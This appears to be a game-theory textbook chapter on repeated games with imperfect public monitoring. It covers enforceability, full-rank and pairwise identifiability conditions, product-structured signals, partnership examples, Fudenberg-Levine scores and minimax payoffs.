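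The test for enforceability is an instance of duality in linear programming, where a set of inequalities has a solution unless some combination of them is contradictory. In *Erratum*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin write the test for a pure profile as a linear program. The program maximises a player's gain when weight shifts from her prescribed action to her other actions, subject to no change in the probability of any outcome. If any such shift raises her payoff, the program can scale it up without limit, and no continuation payoffs can enforce the profile.

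The test has to include mixed deviations. For example, player 1 in version B might have a third option, half effort, which produces a good signal with probability 0.7 and costs her 0.6. Working half the time and shirking half the time produces a good signal with the same probability, though neither action does so alone, and costs her only 0.5 on average. Half effort is therefore unenforceable. Measured in units of today's payoff, her reward for a good signal would have to be at least 3 to stop her from shirking and at most 2 to stop her from working fully. If half effort cost 0.4 instead, any reward between 2 and 3 would enforce it.

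The answer does not depend on δ, because players can rescale the continuation payoffs. Fudenberg, Levine and Takahashi (2007), in *Perfect public equilibrium when players are patient*, show that if w enforces α and delivers v at discount factor δ, then at another discount factor δ′ the same is true of

w′(y) = v + [δ(1 − δ′) / (δ′(1 − δ))] (w(y) − v).

Raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the distance between each continuation payoff and v by a factor of eleven. More patient players can therefore deter detectable deviations with continuation payoffs from a smaller set, but patience does not make hidden deviations easier to detect.

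### Individual full rank

The test is unnecessary for player i when the profile α has individual full rank for her, meaning that the outcome distributions π(·|a_i, α₋ᵢ), one for each of her actions, are linearly independent. Any two different mixed actions of hers then produce different distributions of outcomes, so she has no undetectable deviation.

If α has individual full rank for every player, one can find the continuation payoffs directly by making each player indifferent among all her actions. For player i, this means solving

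(1 − δ) u_i(a_i, α₋ᵢ) + δ Σ_y π(y | a_i, α₋ᵢ) w_i(y) = v_i for every a_i.

The system has one equation for each action and one unknown, w_i(y), for each outcome. Linear independence guarantees a solution for any target v_i, so the same continuation payoffs enforce α and deliver the target payoff v_i. Because the player is indifferent among the actions, this works for mixed profiles as well as pure ones.

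Levin calls individual full rank arguably quite strong, since it requires at least as many possible outcomes as the player has actions. Having enough outcomes does not guarantee it. With the half-effort option, version B has four outcomes and player 1 has three actions, but her actions affect only her own signal, which has two values. The condition therefore fails at both costs of half effort, yet half effort is enforceable when it costs 0.4, so individual full rank is sufficient but not necessary for enforceability.

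Individual full rank also does not limit the size of the continuation payoffs needed. If shirking in version B reduced the chance of a good signal only from 0.9 to 0.89, individual full rank would still hold, but deterring a player from shirking would take a difference of 100(1 − δ)/δ between her continuation payoffs after good and bad signals. Her feasible payoffs span only 4, so δ would have to exceed 0.96 before any feasible continuation payoffs could make her work.

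Both original versions of the partnership satisfy individual full rank at every profile, and at EE both require the same continuation difference, 2.5(1 − δ)/δ. They differ in whether one player can lose that amount without the other also losing it.

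## Product structure

In version B, each player's signal depends only on her own action, so her future payoff can fall after a bad signal while her partner's rises. A product structure extends this to any number of players, actions and signals. The public outcome y = (y_1, …, y_N) has one component for each player, every player sees all the components, and

π(y|a) = π_1(y_1|a_1) × π_2(y_2|a_2) × … × π_N(y_N|a_N).

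Here π_i(y_i|a_i) is the probability of component y_i when player i chooses a_i. The formula requires that only player i can affect her component and that the components are independent given the actions.

The first assumption is not enough without independence. Suppose each partner receives a report that is good half the time, whatever either partner does, but the two reports agree with probability 0.9 if both partners work and 0.5 if exactly one shirks. Comparing the reports gives evidence that someone shirked but not about who did, so the partners are no better off than with a single shared signal.

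### Games with and without it

Perfect monitoring is the limiting case in which each component of the signal equals the corresponding player's action with probability one. In *Informational Requirements for Cooperation*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022) analyse a prisoner's dilemma in which each player's signal matches her action with some probability between one half and one, independently of the other player's signal. Monitoring becomes perfect as that probability approaches one. In another of their examples, each player has her own rare event, whose rate depends on her action.

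Product structure also covers some games in which only one player's action is hidden. If everyone sees what a principal pays, and output depends only on her agent's effort and luck, then the payment is the principal's component and output is the agent's.

Private information can also produce a product structure. Suppose two firms privately learn each month whether their costs are high or low, and then each announces high or low costs. A firm's action is a rule for what to announce, such as telling the truth or always announcing high costs. If the firms' costs are independent, how often a firm announces high costs depends only on its own rule. If fuel prices drive both firms' costs, truthful announcements tend to move together, so the product structure fails.

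Some lies are undetectable even with product structure. For example, if a firm has high costs in half of all months, always announcing the opposite of the truth produces the same distribution of announcements as telling the truth.

Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, call the product structure "very special" but name agency and independent private types as important classes of games that have it. Many of the problems that first interested economists lack this structure. Green and Porter's cartel members see one market price, which depends on every member's output, and the partners in version A see one signal for the whole project.

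### What a shared signal costs

In version A, a bad signal is equally strong evidence against both partners. The resulting loss in payoffs is easiest to calculate in a strongly symmetric equilibrium, in which both partners choose the same action, pure or mixed, after every public history, so their continuation payoffs are always equal.

Let p = 0.9 be the probability of a good signal when both work and q = 0.5 the probability when one shirks. Let v be the highest payoff in any strongly symmetric equilibrium, and suppose the players begin that equilibrium by working. Their continuation payoffs are w_G after a good signal and w_B after a bad one, and neither can exceed v. A player who shirks gains 1 − δ in average payoff today, so deterring her requires

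δ(p − q)(w_G − w_B) ≥ 1 − δ.

Even when both work, they see a bad signal with probability 1 − p and lose the difference between w_G and w_B. Promise keeping therefore gives

v = 2(1 − δ) + δw_G − δ(1 − p)(w_G − w_B)
 ≤ 2(1 − δ) + δv − (1 − δ)(1 − p)/(p − q).

Subtracting δv from both sides and dividing by 1 − δ leaves

v ≤ 2 − (1 − p)/(p − q) = 2 − 0.1/0.4 = 1.75.

The players cannot do better by starting differently. If both shirk in the first period, they get 0 then and at most v afterward, so v ≤ δv and v cannot be positive. If each shirks with probability s < 1, the same calculation gives v ≤ 1.75 − 4s.

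Wolitzky describes an equilibrium that reaches 1.75, which he calls tolerant grim trigger. The partners work until a bad signal, then use a public draw to continue working with probability φ and otherwise shirk for ever. The best φ is the largest one that still deters shirking. Since w_G = v and w_B = φv, it satisfies

1 − φ = (1 − δ)/(δ(p − q)v) = (1 − δ)/(0.7δ).

This is a valid probability only if δ(3p − 2q) ≥ 1, which means δ must be at least about 0.59. If δ is lower, a player would shirk today even if every bad signal led to permanent shirking.

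Patience beyond this point does not raise the payoff. At δ = 0.9, the partners end cooperation after about 16% of bad signals, and cooperation lasts 63 periods on average. At δ = 0.99, they need to end it after only 1.4% of bad signals, and it lasts about 693 periods. But the more patient partners value the future eleven times as highly relative to a single period, so the rarer punishment lowers their payoff by just as much.

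The loss from tolerant grim trigger depends on how often the partners see a bad signal when both work, relative to how much shirking raises that probability. Suppose instead that the signal is good with probability 0.5 if both work and 0.1 if one shirks. Shirking still lowers this probability by 0.4, but now half of all periods end in a bad signal even when both work. The loss is then 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, which leaves each partner only 0.75.

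The partners might try to avoid the loss by giving the two players different roles after a bad signal, for example by having player 1 work while player 2 shirks for a while. As Wolitzky explains, this strengthens player 1's incentive to work today but weakens player 2's, because player 2 would profit from a bad signal.

The same calculation limits the total payoff in every PPE of version A. Let T be the highest such total. For both partners to work, each one's continuation payoff must fall by at least 2.5(1 − δ)/δ after a bad signal. Bad signals occur one time in ten, so each partner's expected loss, discounted to today, is at least 0.25(1 − δ). Therefore T ≤ 4(1 − δ) + δT − 0.5(1 − δ), which gives T ≤ 3.5. If the partners mix, with probabilities of shirking that sum to s, the limit is 3.5 − 4s. If one of them shirks for certain, today's total is at most 2. Tolerant grim trigger gives a total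 of 3.5, the highest possible in any PPE.

With other shared signals, mixing can raise the best payoff slightly. Cavounidis and colleagues use the same payoff table with a signal that is good with probability 0.9 if both work, 0.8 if one shirks and 0.1 if both shirk. In the limit of very patient players, the best equal payoff in a PPE is 1 without mixing and about 1.04 with it. At the optimum, each player shirks roughly 5% of the time, because one player's shirking makes the other's much easier to detect.

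Separate signals do not help if the partners must always receive equal payoffs. In version B, a punishment that falls on both partners works best when it follows only a bad signal about each of them. Both signals are bad with probability 0.01 when both partners work and 0.05 when one shirks, so the expected loss is 0.01/(0.05 − 0.01) = 0.25, as in version A. The highest strongly symmetric payoff is again 1.75, and the partners need a δ of about 0.935 to reach it. To gain from the product structure, they must let one partner's payoff fall while the other's rises.

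### Inefficiency that patience does not remove

The partnership game studied by Radner and colleagues has a similar problem, but the partners choose how hard to work instead of whether to work or shirk. Partner i chooses an effort a_i ≥ 0 and has an expected payoff of the probability of success, a_1 + a_2 (capped at one), minus c·a_i². With c = 2.8, repeating the game can raise each partner's average payoff only from 0.27 to 0.30, while efficient effort would give 0.36.

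A short calculation for equal efforts explains these numbers. Suppose each partner is supposed to choose effort a. At the margin, more effort costs 2ca and adds only 1 to her own payoff today. To make her choose a, failure must cost her a further 2ca − 1 in future payoffs, measured in units of one period's payoff. The project fails with probability 1 − 2a, so she is left with at most

2a − ca² − (1 − 2a)(2ca − 1) = 3ca² − 2ca + 1.

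At the static equilibrium effort, 1/(2c) or about 0.18, she needs no extra incentive and gets 0.27. At the efficient effort, 1/c or about 0.36, the project still fails 29% of the time and each failure must lower her payoff by 1, which leaves her with 0.07. At an effort of 0.5, the project never fails, so the partners never carry out the punishment and each gets 0.30. The expression is convex in a, so no effort between 0.18 and 0.5 gives her more than the better of those two endpoints.

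The best equilibrium for these partners therefore has them overwork. Each chooses effort 0.5 until the first failure, after which both play the static equilibrium forever. With c = 2.8, this is an equilibrium when δ is at least 56/57, or about 0.982. Overwork lowers each partner's payoff by 0.06 compared with efficient effort, but it prevents the chance failures that would otherwise trigger punishment.

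Radner and colleagues also prove their bound for unequal efforts in pure strategies, and state that a longer argument extends it to mixed strategies. For c between about 2.79 and 3, a straight line separates all equilibrium payoff vectors, at every δ below 1, from all efficient payoff vectors that give each partner at least 0. The equilibrium payoffs do not approach efficiency as δ rises towards 1.

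The result changes abruptly if the partners do not discount at all. Radner shows that partners who care only about their long-run average payoff can sustain efficient efforts. Payoffs in any finite number of periods do not affect that average, so partners can collect as much evidence as they like before punishing anyone. With discounting, the punishments that bad luck sets off reduce their payoffs.

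Repeated principal-agent games do not have this discontinuity. Radner's *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting* (1985) constructs equilibria that come arbitrarily close to any efficient outcome that both players prefer to a static equilibrium, provided the players are patient enough. The equilibria use "review strategies", in which the principal judges the agent by results over many periods.

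Radner and colleagues believed their example was representative of discounted partnerships in general, and cited a workshop paper by Fudenberg and Maskin in support. Four years later, Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, gave a narrower explanation. The partners have many possible efforts but only two outcomes, so many effort pairs must produce the same distribution of outcomes. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin also noted that earlier papers had found inefficient cartels because they considered only symmetric equilibria, and that the inefficiency disappears in the limit once firms can use asymmetric ones. Whether players who share a signal can achieve efficiency therefore depends on whether they can statistically identify a deviator.

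### Telling two players' deviations apart

Pairwise identifiability makes this requirement precise. Suppose player i shifts some probability from one action to another while the others follow the profile α. This changes the distribution of public outcomes. Let D_i be the set of all changes she can cause in this way, including their multiples and negatives. In symbols, it contains every vector

Σ_{a_i} c(a_i) π(·|a_i, α₋ᵢ), where the weights c(a_i) sum to zero.

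The profile α is pairwise identifiable for players i and j if D_i and D_j have only the zero vector in common. A deviation by i that changes the outcome distribution then never has the same effect on it as a deviation by j.

The difference between the two versions of the partnership is clear at EE. The table lists how each player's shirking changes the probability of each outcome.

| | A: good | A: bad | B: both good | B: only 1's good | B: only 2's good | B: both bad |
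|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 shirks** | −0.40 | +0.40 | −0.36 | −0.04 | +0.36 | +0.04 |
| **Player 2 shirks** | −0.40 | +0.40 | −0.36 | +0.36 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

In version A the two changes are identical. In version B neither is a multiple of the other, so only the zero vector belongs to both D_1 and D_2.

Under a product structure, every profile is pairwise identifiable for every pair of players. To prove this, let ρ_k(y_k) be the probability of component y_k when player k follows α. A change caused by player i affects only her own component, so it has the form

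d_i(y_i) × (the product of ρ_k(y_k) over all k other than i).

The numbers d_i(y_i) sum to zero because probabilities sum to one. A change caused by player j has the same form, with some d_j(y_j) in place of d_i(y_i).

Suppose the two changes are equal. For a fixed y_i, summing player i's change over all values of the other components gives d_i(y_i), because each ρ_k sums to one. Summing player j's change in the same way gives ρ_i(y_i) times the sum of the d_j(y_j), which is zero. Hence d_i(y_i) = 0 for every y_i, and the common change is zero. A detectable deviation by player i therefore changes the distribution of y_i, which a deviation by player j cannot do.

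The proof works for both pure and mixed profiles and does not require accurate signals. Even if shirking barely affected a player's signal, the players could tell whose behaviour had changed with enough data. Sugaya and Wolitzky therefore assume pairwise identifiability for their folk theorem in general, but not for product structures.

### The rank formula

Economists often state pairwise identifiability as a condition on matrices. Let P_i be the matrix with one row for each of player i's actions, listing the probabilities of all outcomes when she chooses that action and the others follow α. Let P_ij be P_i stacked on top of P_j. Then α is pairwise identifiable for players i and j exactly when

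rank P_ij = rank P_i + rank P_j − 1.

The distribution π(·|α) and the changes in D_i together span the row space of P_i. The entries of π(·|α) sum to one and those of any change sum to zero, so π(·|α) adds one dimension to D_i. The rank of P_i is 1 + dim D_i, and likewise for P_j. The rows of the stacked matrix span π(·|α) and all the changes in D_i and D_j, so its rank is 1 + dim D_i + dim D_j − dim(D_i ∩ D_j). This rank equals the right-hand side of the formula exactly when D_i and D_j share only the zero vector.

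In both versions of the partnership, P_1 and P_2 have rank 2 at EE, so P_12 needs rank 3. It has rank 3 in version B but only rank 2 in version A, which is the highest rank possible with a two-valued shared signal.

Pairwise full rank is a stronger condition that many folk theorems use. It requires P_ij to have rank |A_i| + |A_j| − 1, the highest possible, where |A_i| is the number of actions player i has. The condition holds when α is pairwise identifiable for i and j and has individual full rank for both. It guarantees that each player's deviations are detectable and distinguishable from the other's.

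Product structure does not guarantee pairwise full rank, because individual full rank can fail. It fails for player 1 in version B with the half-effort option. P_1 still has rank 2 and P_12 still has rank 3, so the profile is pairwise identifiable, but pairwise full rank would require P_12 to have rank 4. The players can still be sure that player 2 did not cause a change in player 1's signal.

Pairwise identifiability can also hold without product structure. Suppose a project can be good, late or faulty, with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 when both partners work. If player 1 shirks, the probability of a late project rises to 0.45. If player 2 shirks, the probability of a faulty project rises to 0.45. The partners can therefore distinguish their deviations at EE, even though there is only one project. The 1994 theorem of Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin covers cases like this too. Product structure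 is special because it makes every profile pairwise identifiable and also deals with private strategies.

### Private strategies add no payoffs

In version C of the partnership, players can do better than in any PPE by letting their play depend on their own past actions. This is impossible under a product structure if every value of a player's component of the public signal can occur whatever she does, as in version B. Any payoff vector that players can obtain in a Nash equilibrium with private strategies is then also a PPE payoff vector. The proof replaces each player's private strategy with its average, given the public signals so far.

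1. *Past actions are independent given the signals.* Let the players use any strategies σ, private or public. The probability of a particular sequence of actions and signals is a product of terms. For each player and period, one term is the probability that she chooses her action given past signals and her own past actions, and another is π_i(y_i|a_i), the probability of her component. No term involves the hidden actions of two players, so we can group the terms by player. Given the public history h, the players' private histories are therefore independent. How likely each of player i's private histories is depends on h and her own strategy, but not on what anyone else has done.

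2. *Define the public average.* After h, let player i choose each action with the probability that σ_i would lead her to choose it, averaged over her possible private histories given h. Call this public strategy σ̄_i.

3. *The other players cannot tell the difference.* Take any player j, even one who has deviated. By step 1, her own past actions tell her nothing more about what player i has done once she knows h. She therefore expects player i to choose according to σ̄_i(h), whether i really uses σ_i or σ̄_i. Applying this period by period shows that every strategy of player j earns the same against σ̄₋ⱼ as against σ₋ⱼ.

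4. *Averaging preserves optimality.* Against public strategies, the actions that are optimal after h do not depend on player j's own past actions. Since σ is an equilibrium and every public history can occur, every action that σ_j leads her to use after h must be optimal. The average σ̄_j uses only those actions, so it is also optimal after every h. The public averages therefore form a PPE. Player j gets the same payoff as before, because both σ_j and σ̄_j are best replies to σ̄₋ⱼ.

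For example, suppose player 2 in version B shirks with probability 0.05 in the first period and, after a bad signal about her, repeats her first-period action in the second. Given that signal, the probability that she shirked is 0.025/(0.025 + 0.095), or about 0.21. Player 1 therefore expects her to shirk with probability 0.21 in the second period, whatever he did in the first. If her strategy is optimal, both actions must be optimal for her after that signal, so she does equally well if she shirks with probability 0.21 regardless of her first-period action.

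Step 1 fails in version C. Suppose each player shirks with probability 0.05 and both then see a bad signal. A player who worked assigns probability 0.095 to her partner having shirked, while a player who shirked assigns it probability 0.156. Because each player's beliefs depend on her own action, a public strategy cannot reproduce what each expects of the other. The same happens in the number-picking game of Mailath and colleagues.

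If some signals are impossible after some actions, a Nash equilibrium may rely on threats after histories that never occur, and step 4 no longer applies to those histories. The result then holds for sequential equilibrium. Under a product structure, when all players make rare, independent mistakes, their private histories remain independent given the signals, so they are also independent under the limiting beliefs. Sequential equilibrium also requires each player's strategy to be optimal after every history, so the averaging argument works again.

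The proof relies on players choosing their actions independently and learning nothing about others' actions except through the public signals. A mediator who privately gave the players correlated advice would invalidate the first step, because each player's advice would be informative about the others' advice. Sugaya and Wolitzky study a game with such a mediator, who sees the signals while the players see only their own advice, and note that it allows at least as many equilibrium outcomes as the original game.

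## Scores: how much total payoff incentives allow in each direction

A short calculation showed that no PPE of version A gives the partners a total of more than 3.5. The only fact it used about the future is that, after any signal, the partners' continuation payoffs cannot add up to more than the highest total that any PPE gives. The same reasoning works with any number of players and with unequal weights on their payoffs. *Efficiency and Observability with Long-Run and Short-Run Players* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1994) turned it into a general method for finding the payoffs available to very patient players. The method is to solve a one-period problem for each way of weighting the players' payoffs.

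### The linear program

Give each player i a weight λ_i, which may be positive, negative or zero, as long as the weights are not all zero. The vector λ = (λ_1, …, λ_N) is a direction in the space of payoffs, and

λ·v = λ_1 v_1 + … + λ_N v_N

is the weighted total of the payoff vector v. With λ = (1,1), it is the partners' total payoff. With (2,1), player 1's payoff counts double, and with (1,0), only her payoff counts. If a player's weight is negative, the weighted total rises when her payoff falls.

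It helps to measure changes in continuation payoffs in units of one period's payoff. If the players are expecting v and signal y leads to the continuation payoffs w(y), let

x(y) = [δ/(1 − δ)] (w(y) − v).

In the partnership, the difference in continuation payoffs that deters shirking is 2.5(1 − δ)/δ. In the new units it is 2.5, whatever the discount factor.

For a given profile α and direction λ, the program chooses v and x(y) to make λ·v as large as possible, subject to three conditions:

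- *Promise keeping:* v_i = u_i(α) + Σ_y π(y|α) x_i(y) for every player i.
- *Incentives:* v_i ≥ u_i(a_i, α₋ᵢ) + Σ_y π(y|a_i, α₋ᵢ) x_i(y) for every player i and every action a_i.
- *No creation of value:* λ·x(y) ≤ 0 for every signal y.

The first two conditions are the ones that define decomposability, written in terms of x. Substituting w(y) = v + [(1 − δ)/δ] x(y) into the old promise-keeping condition gives

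v = (1 − δ) u(α) + δv + (1 − δ) Σ_y π(y|α) x(y).

Subtracting δv from both sides and dividing by 1 − δ gives the new condition, which does not contain δ. The discount factor cancels from the incentive constraints in the same way. The third condition is equivalent to λ·w(y) ≤ λ·v, so continuation payoffs may shift value between players or destroy it, but their weighted total may not exceed that of v. Since δ does not appear in the program, the solution is the same for patient and impatient players.

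The score of α in direction λ, written k*(α, λ), is the highest λ·v that satisfies the conditions. If no continuation payoffs can enforce α, its score is −∞. The score of direction λ, written k*(λ), is the supremum of k*(α, λ) over all mixed profiles α.

The score is a supremum because there may be no best profile, as Fudenberg and Levine (1989) point out in *Equilibrium Payoffs with Long-Run and Short-Run Players and Imperfect Public Information*. Suppose a worker's shirking becomes public only when an inspector makes a costly check. If the inspector checks with a small probability ε, a penalty proportional to 1/ε deters shirking, and the expected cost of checking is close to zero. The score rises as ε falls, but if ε is zero, nothing deters shirking. The program can get arbitrarily close to the payoffs without inspection because it doesn't limit the size of x(y).

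For each vector of weights λ, the score k*(λ) is an upper limit on the weighted total λ·v. The payoff vectors v within this limit form a half-space, which for two players is everything on one side of a straight line. Doubling all the weights doubles the score and leaves the half-space unchanged, so only the direction of λ matters. M is the set of payoff vectors that lie in all of these half-spaces.

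### Why no equilibrium lies outside M

E(δ) is contained in M for every δ. To prove this, fix a direction λ and let v be a payoff vector in E(δ) with the highest weighted total λ·v. Such a vector exists because E(δ) is closed and bounded. Some profile α and continuation payoffs w(y) in E(δ) decompose v. Since v has the highest weighted total in E(δ), λ·w(y) ≤ λ·v after every signal, and hence λ·x(y) ≤ 0. Together, v and x therefore satisfy all three conditions of the program for α, which gives

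λ·v ≤ k*(α, λ) ≤ k*(λ).

Every other vector in E(δ) has a weighted total no higher than λ·v, so all of E(δ) lies in the half-space for λ. This holds for every direction, so E(δ) lies in M.

The conclusion still holds with a public draw at the start of each period, but the set of equilibrium payoffs may then not be closed, so it may have no highest weighted total. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore start from a payoff vector whose weighted total is close to the least upper bound. They lower all its continuation payoffs by the same small amount, which brings those payoffs within the limit without changing incentives.

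The proof does not assume that players are patient, so M limits equilibrium payoffs at every discount factor. The limit is tighter in some games than in others. In version A, tolerant grim trigger reaches the limit of 3.5 on the total payoff once δ is about 0.59. In version B at δ = 0.3, (0,0) is the only equilibrium payoff vector. M contains much more because the program does not require that the stage game can provide the continuation payoffs.

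As δ tends to 1, the required differences shrink, and E(δ) fills M as long as M has as many dimensions as there are players. *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues, 2011) develops an algorithm of this kind for games in which the players' situation changes over time. The algorithm applies when the initial situation does not affect the equilibrium payoffs available in the limit.

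### Moving value without losing any

Weighting the promise-keeping conditions by λ and adding them up gives

λ·v = λ·u(α) + Σ_y π(y|α) λ·x(y) ≤ λ·u(α).

Incentives therefore cannot raise a profile's score above the weighted total of its stage-game payoffs. This also shows that M lies inside the feasible set V.

The score reaches λ·u(α) if some x(y) satisfies the incentive constraints and λ·x(y) = 0 after every signal. The profile α is then called orthogonally enforceable in direction λ, because the vector x(y) is at right angles to λ. With λ = (1,1), one player gains exactly what the other loses.

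In version B, the partners can enforce EE by transferring 2.5 from a player to her partner whenever the player's signal is bad. If both signals are bad, the two transfers cancel.

| Signals | x_1 | x_2 | Probability if both work | Probability if player 1 shirks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both good | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Only 1's good | +2.5 | −2.5 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Only 2's good | −2.5 | +2.5 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
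| Both bad | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

If both work, player 1 is as likely to receive the transfer as to make it. Her expected transfer is 0.09 × 2.5 − 0.09 × 2.5 = 0, so v_1 = u_1(EE) = 2. If she shirks, she gets 3 today, but her expected transfer is 0.05 × 2.5 − 0.45 × 2.5 = −1, which again leaves her with 2. She gains nothing by shirking, and by symmetry neither does player 2. The score of EE in direction (1,1) is 2 + 2 = 4, the highest total in the stage game.

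Wolitzky describes a version in which the partners make these transfers in money and both can observe the payments. A player with a bad signal pays her partner 2.5, and if she refuses, both shirk forever. Paying costs her 2.5(1 − δ) in average payoff, while refusing costs her 2δ in lost cooperation, so she pays if δ is at least 5/9. The partners then work in every period and each gets exactly 2.

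Without money, the players have to make the transfers through future play, which they cannot do from (2,2) itself. At δ = 0.99, a transfer from player 1 to player 2 would require continuation payoffs of about (1.975, 2.025), which add up to 4, but (2,2) is the only feasible vector with that total. Patient players can make almost the same transfers if they aim for payoffs slightly inside V, so a score of 4 is a limit that they approach.

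In version A, both values of x must be at least 2.5 lower after a bad signal than after a good one, so the partners cannot avoid a loss. The earlier calculation for version A therefore still applies, and no profile scores above 3.5. Setting x = (0,0) after a good signal and (−2.5, −2.5) after a bad one enforces EE and reaches this score, so k*(1,1) = 3.5.

### Other weights in the partnership

The gap between the two versions depends on how the players' payoffs are weighted. The scores for four directions are as follows.

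| Weights | Highest weighted total in the stage game | Score in version A | Score in version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| (2,1) | 6 | 5.25 | 6 |
| (3,1) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| (1,0) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With weights (2,1), the best profile is still EE. In version A, each player has an expected loss of 0.25 from punishments, and player 1's loss counts double, so the score is 6 − 0.75 = 5.25.

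With weights (3,1), SE and EE both give a weighted total of 8, and in version A the players can enforce SE without any loss. Player 2 has to work, so she gains 1.25 after a good signal and loses 1.25 after a bad one. Player 1's payoff counts three times as much, so a transfer to her of a third of that amount in the opposite direction keeps the weighted total unchanged. The signal is good half the time, so both expected transfers are zero. Including transfers, player 2 gets −1 whether she works or shirks. Player 1 gains from bad signals, which strengthens her incentive to shirk, as SE requires.

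This makes precise Radner and colleagues' informal explanation of why agency does better than partnership. In version A, the loss appears only when the best profile requires both players to work, so the two versions have the same score whenever one player's payoff has at least three times the weight of the other's.

A profile can have a score of λ·u(α) even when the players have to destroy value to enforce it. Fudenberg and Levine had stated that this was impossible, but Fudenberg and colleagues corrected them, noting that it is impossible only if every outcome can occur when the players follow α. In Radner and colleagues' example of the overworking partners, each partner would have to lose at least 1.8 after a failure, so no transfer between them can enforce their efforts. But the project never fails at those efforts, so they keep the full total of 0.6.

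### More than two players

Fudenberg and Levine show that, with a product structure, transfers like those in version B work for any number of players. Suppose some continuation payoffs x(y) enforce α. Player i's action affects only her own component y_i of the signal, so we can replace x_i(y) with its average over the other components, given y_i. Each of her actions gives her the same expected payoff under this average, f_i(y_i), as under x_i(y). Subtracting a constant from f_i makes its expected value zero when she follows α.

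Now take any direction in which at least two players have non-zero weights, and number the players so that these include players 1 and 2. Player 1 absorbs everyone else's gains and losses, and player 2 absorbs player 1's:

x_1(y) = f_1(y_1) − (1/λ_1) [λ_2 f_2(y_2) + … + λ_N f_N(y_N)]

x_2(y) = f_2(y_2) − (λ_1/λ_2) f_1(y_1)

x_i(y) = f_i(y_i) for every other player i.

The weighted total of these changes is zero after every signal. Each player's incentives are the same as under f_i alone, because the amounts she absorbs depend only on components that she cannot affect. Every enforceable profile is therefore orthogonally enforceable in all of these directions. The averaging argument requires only enforceability, whereas Fudenberg and Levine assumed that a player's actions produce linearly independent distributions of her own component. The argument therefore applies to half effort in version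 B when half effort costs 0.4, even though individual full rank fails there.

Suppose three partners have weights (2,1,1), and each needs a penalty of 2.5 after a bad signal about her. When player 1 loses 2.5, player 2 has to gain 5, because player 1's payoff counts double. When player 2 or player 3 loses 2.5, player 1 gains only 1.25.

Without a product structure, one can start with pairs of players. Wolitzky notes that if a profile is orthogonally enforceable in every direction with exactly two non-zero weights, it is also orthogonally enforceable in directions with more non-zero weights. With three players, one set of transfers balances players 1 and 2 and gives both the right incentives, another does the same for players 1 and 3, and a third for players 2 and 3. Each player's x_i is the average of her transfers in the two sets that involve her. Both sets make her action optimal, so the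 average does too. The weighted total is half the sum of the three pairs' weighted totals, which are all zero, so it is also zero. With more players, each player's x_i is the average over all her pairs.

Pairwise full rank guarantees that the balanced transfers for each pair exist. If player j's transfer offsets player i's, there is one unknown, x_i(y), for each signal y, and together these unknowns must make both players indifferent among all their actions. This gives |A_i| + |A_j| equations, one of which follows from the others, and pairwise full rank makes the rest linearly independent.

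If only player i has a nonzero weight, the other players' continuation payoffs cannot offset changes in hers. Orthogonal enforcement then requires x_i(y) = 0 after every signal y, so her action must maximise her current payoff given the others' actions. When her weight is positive, the score is her highest stage-game payoff, provided the others' actions are enforceable. She has no reason to deviate from the profile that gives her this payoff, and the others' continuation payoffs can take any values that deter them from deviating. When her weight is negative, the aim is to make her payoff as low as possible, but her ability to respond to the others' actions limits how low it can go.

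### When payoffs have too few dimensions

M can be too large if it has fewer dimensions than there are players. Fudenberg and Maskin's standard example has three players who each choose 0 or 1 and observe one another's actions. All get 1 if they choose the same number, and all get 0 otherwise. Their payoffs are always equal, so the feasible set is the line segment from (0,0,0) to (1,1,1).

The program gives this whole segment as M, but patient players cannot get close to its lower end. Suppose player 2 should choose 1 while the others choose 0. Everyone gets 0, and player 2 could gain 1 by switching. In the program, a transfer of 1 from her to player 1 after she switches can deter her. This transfer is impossible in the actual game, because any future that is worse for player 2 is equally bad for player 1.

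In *Perfect public equilibrium when players are patient*, Fudenberg and colleagues solved this problem by repeating the calculation with a further constraint:

1. Find M as before. If it has as many dimensions as the space of payoffs in which the program allowed continuation payoffs to lie, stop.

2. Otherwise, take the smallest line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space that contains the result. Solve the program again, now requiring the stage-game payoffs and all continuation payoffs to lie in that space, and using only directions parallel to it.

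3. Repeat until the dimension stops falling or only a single point remains. Each further round removes at least one dimension, so the procedure always ends.

If strategies are unrestricted and only one point remains, that point must be the payoff vector of a static Nash equilibrium. The final set contains E(δ) at every discount factor, by the same argument as before, and E(δ) converges to this set as δ tends to 1.

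In the three-player example, the second round requires x_1 = x_2 = x_3. Everyone can still get 1, but the lower limit changes. Whatever mixed actions the players use, at least two of them each put probability at least 1/2 on the same number. By choosing that number, the third player can match them both with probability at least 1/4. If v is the lowest common payoff, continuation payoffs cannot be below it, so this player can guarantee herself at least (1 − δ)/4 + δv. Incentives therefore require v ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δv, so v ≥ 1/4. If all three players mix evenly between 0 and 1, each gets exactly 1/4, and the limit set runs from (1/4, 1/4, 1/4) to (1,1,1).

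The same procedure applies when theorists restrict the strategies themselves. For strongly symmetric equilibria of the partnership, the program starts with x_1 = x_2. In both versions, it gives each player a maximum of 1.75, which matches the direct calculation.

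## The minimax payoff as the lower bound

When the only non-zero weight is a negative one on player i's payoff, the score depends on how low the others can push her while she responds as well as she can. That payoff is her minimax payoff,

m_i = min over α₋ᵢ of max over a_i of u_i(a_i, α₋ᵢ),

where the others choose their mixed actions independently. How low it is can depend on whether the others can randomise and, with three or more players, on whether they can coordinate their randomising in secret.

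### Pure, mixed and correlated minimax

Suppose players 1 and 2 each put a hand up or keep it down. At the same time, player 3 guesses how many hands are up. She gets 1 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong. Players 1 and 2 always get 0.

| What players 1 and 2 do | No hands up | One hand up | Two hands up | Player 3's best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure actions (both up) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
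| Independent mixing (each up with probability 2/3) | 1/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| Secretly correlated actions | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

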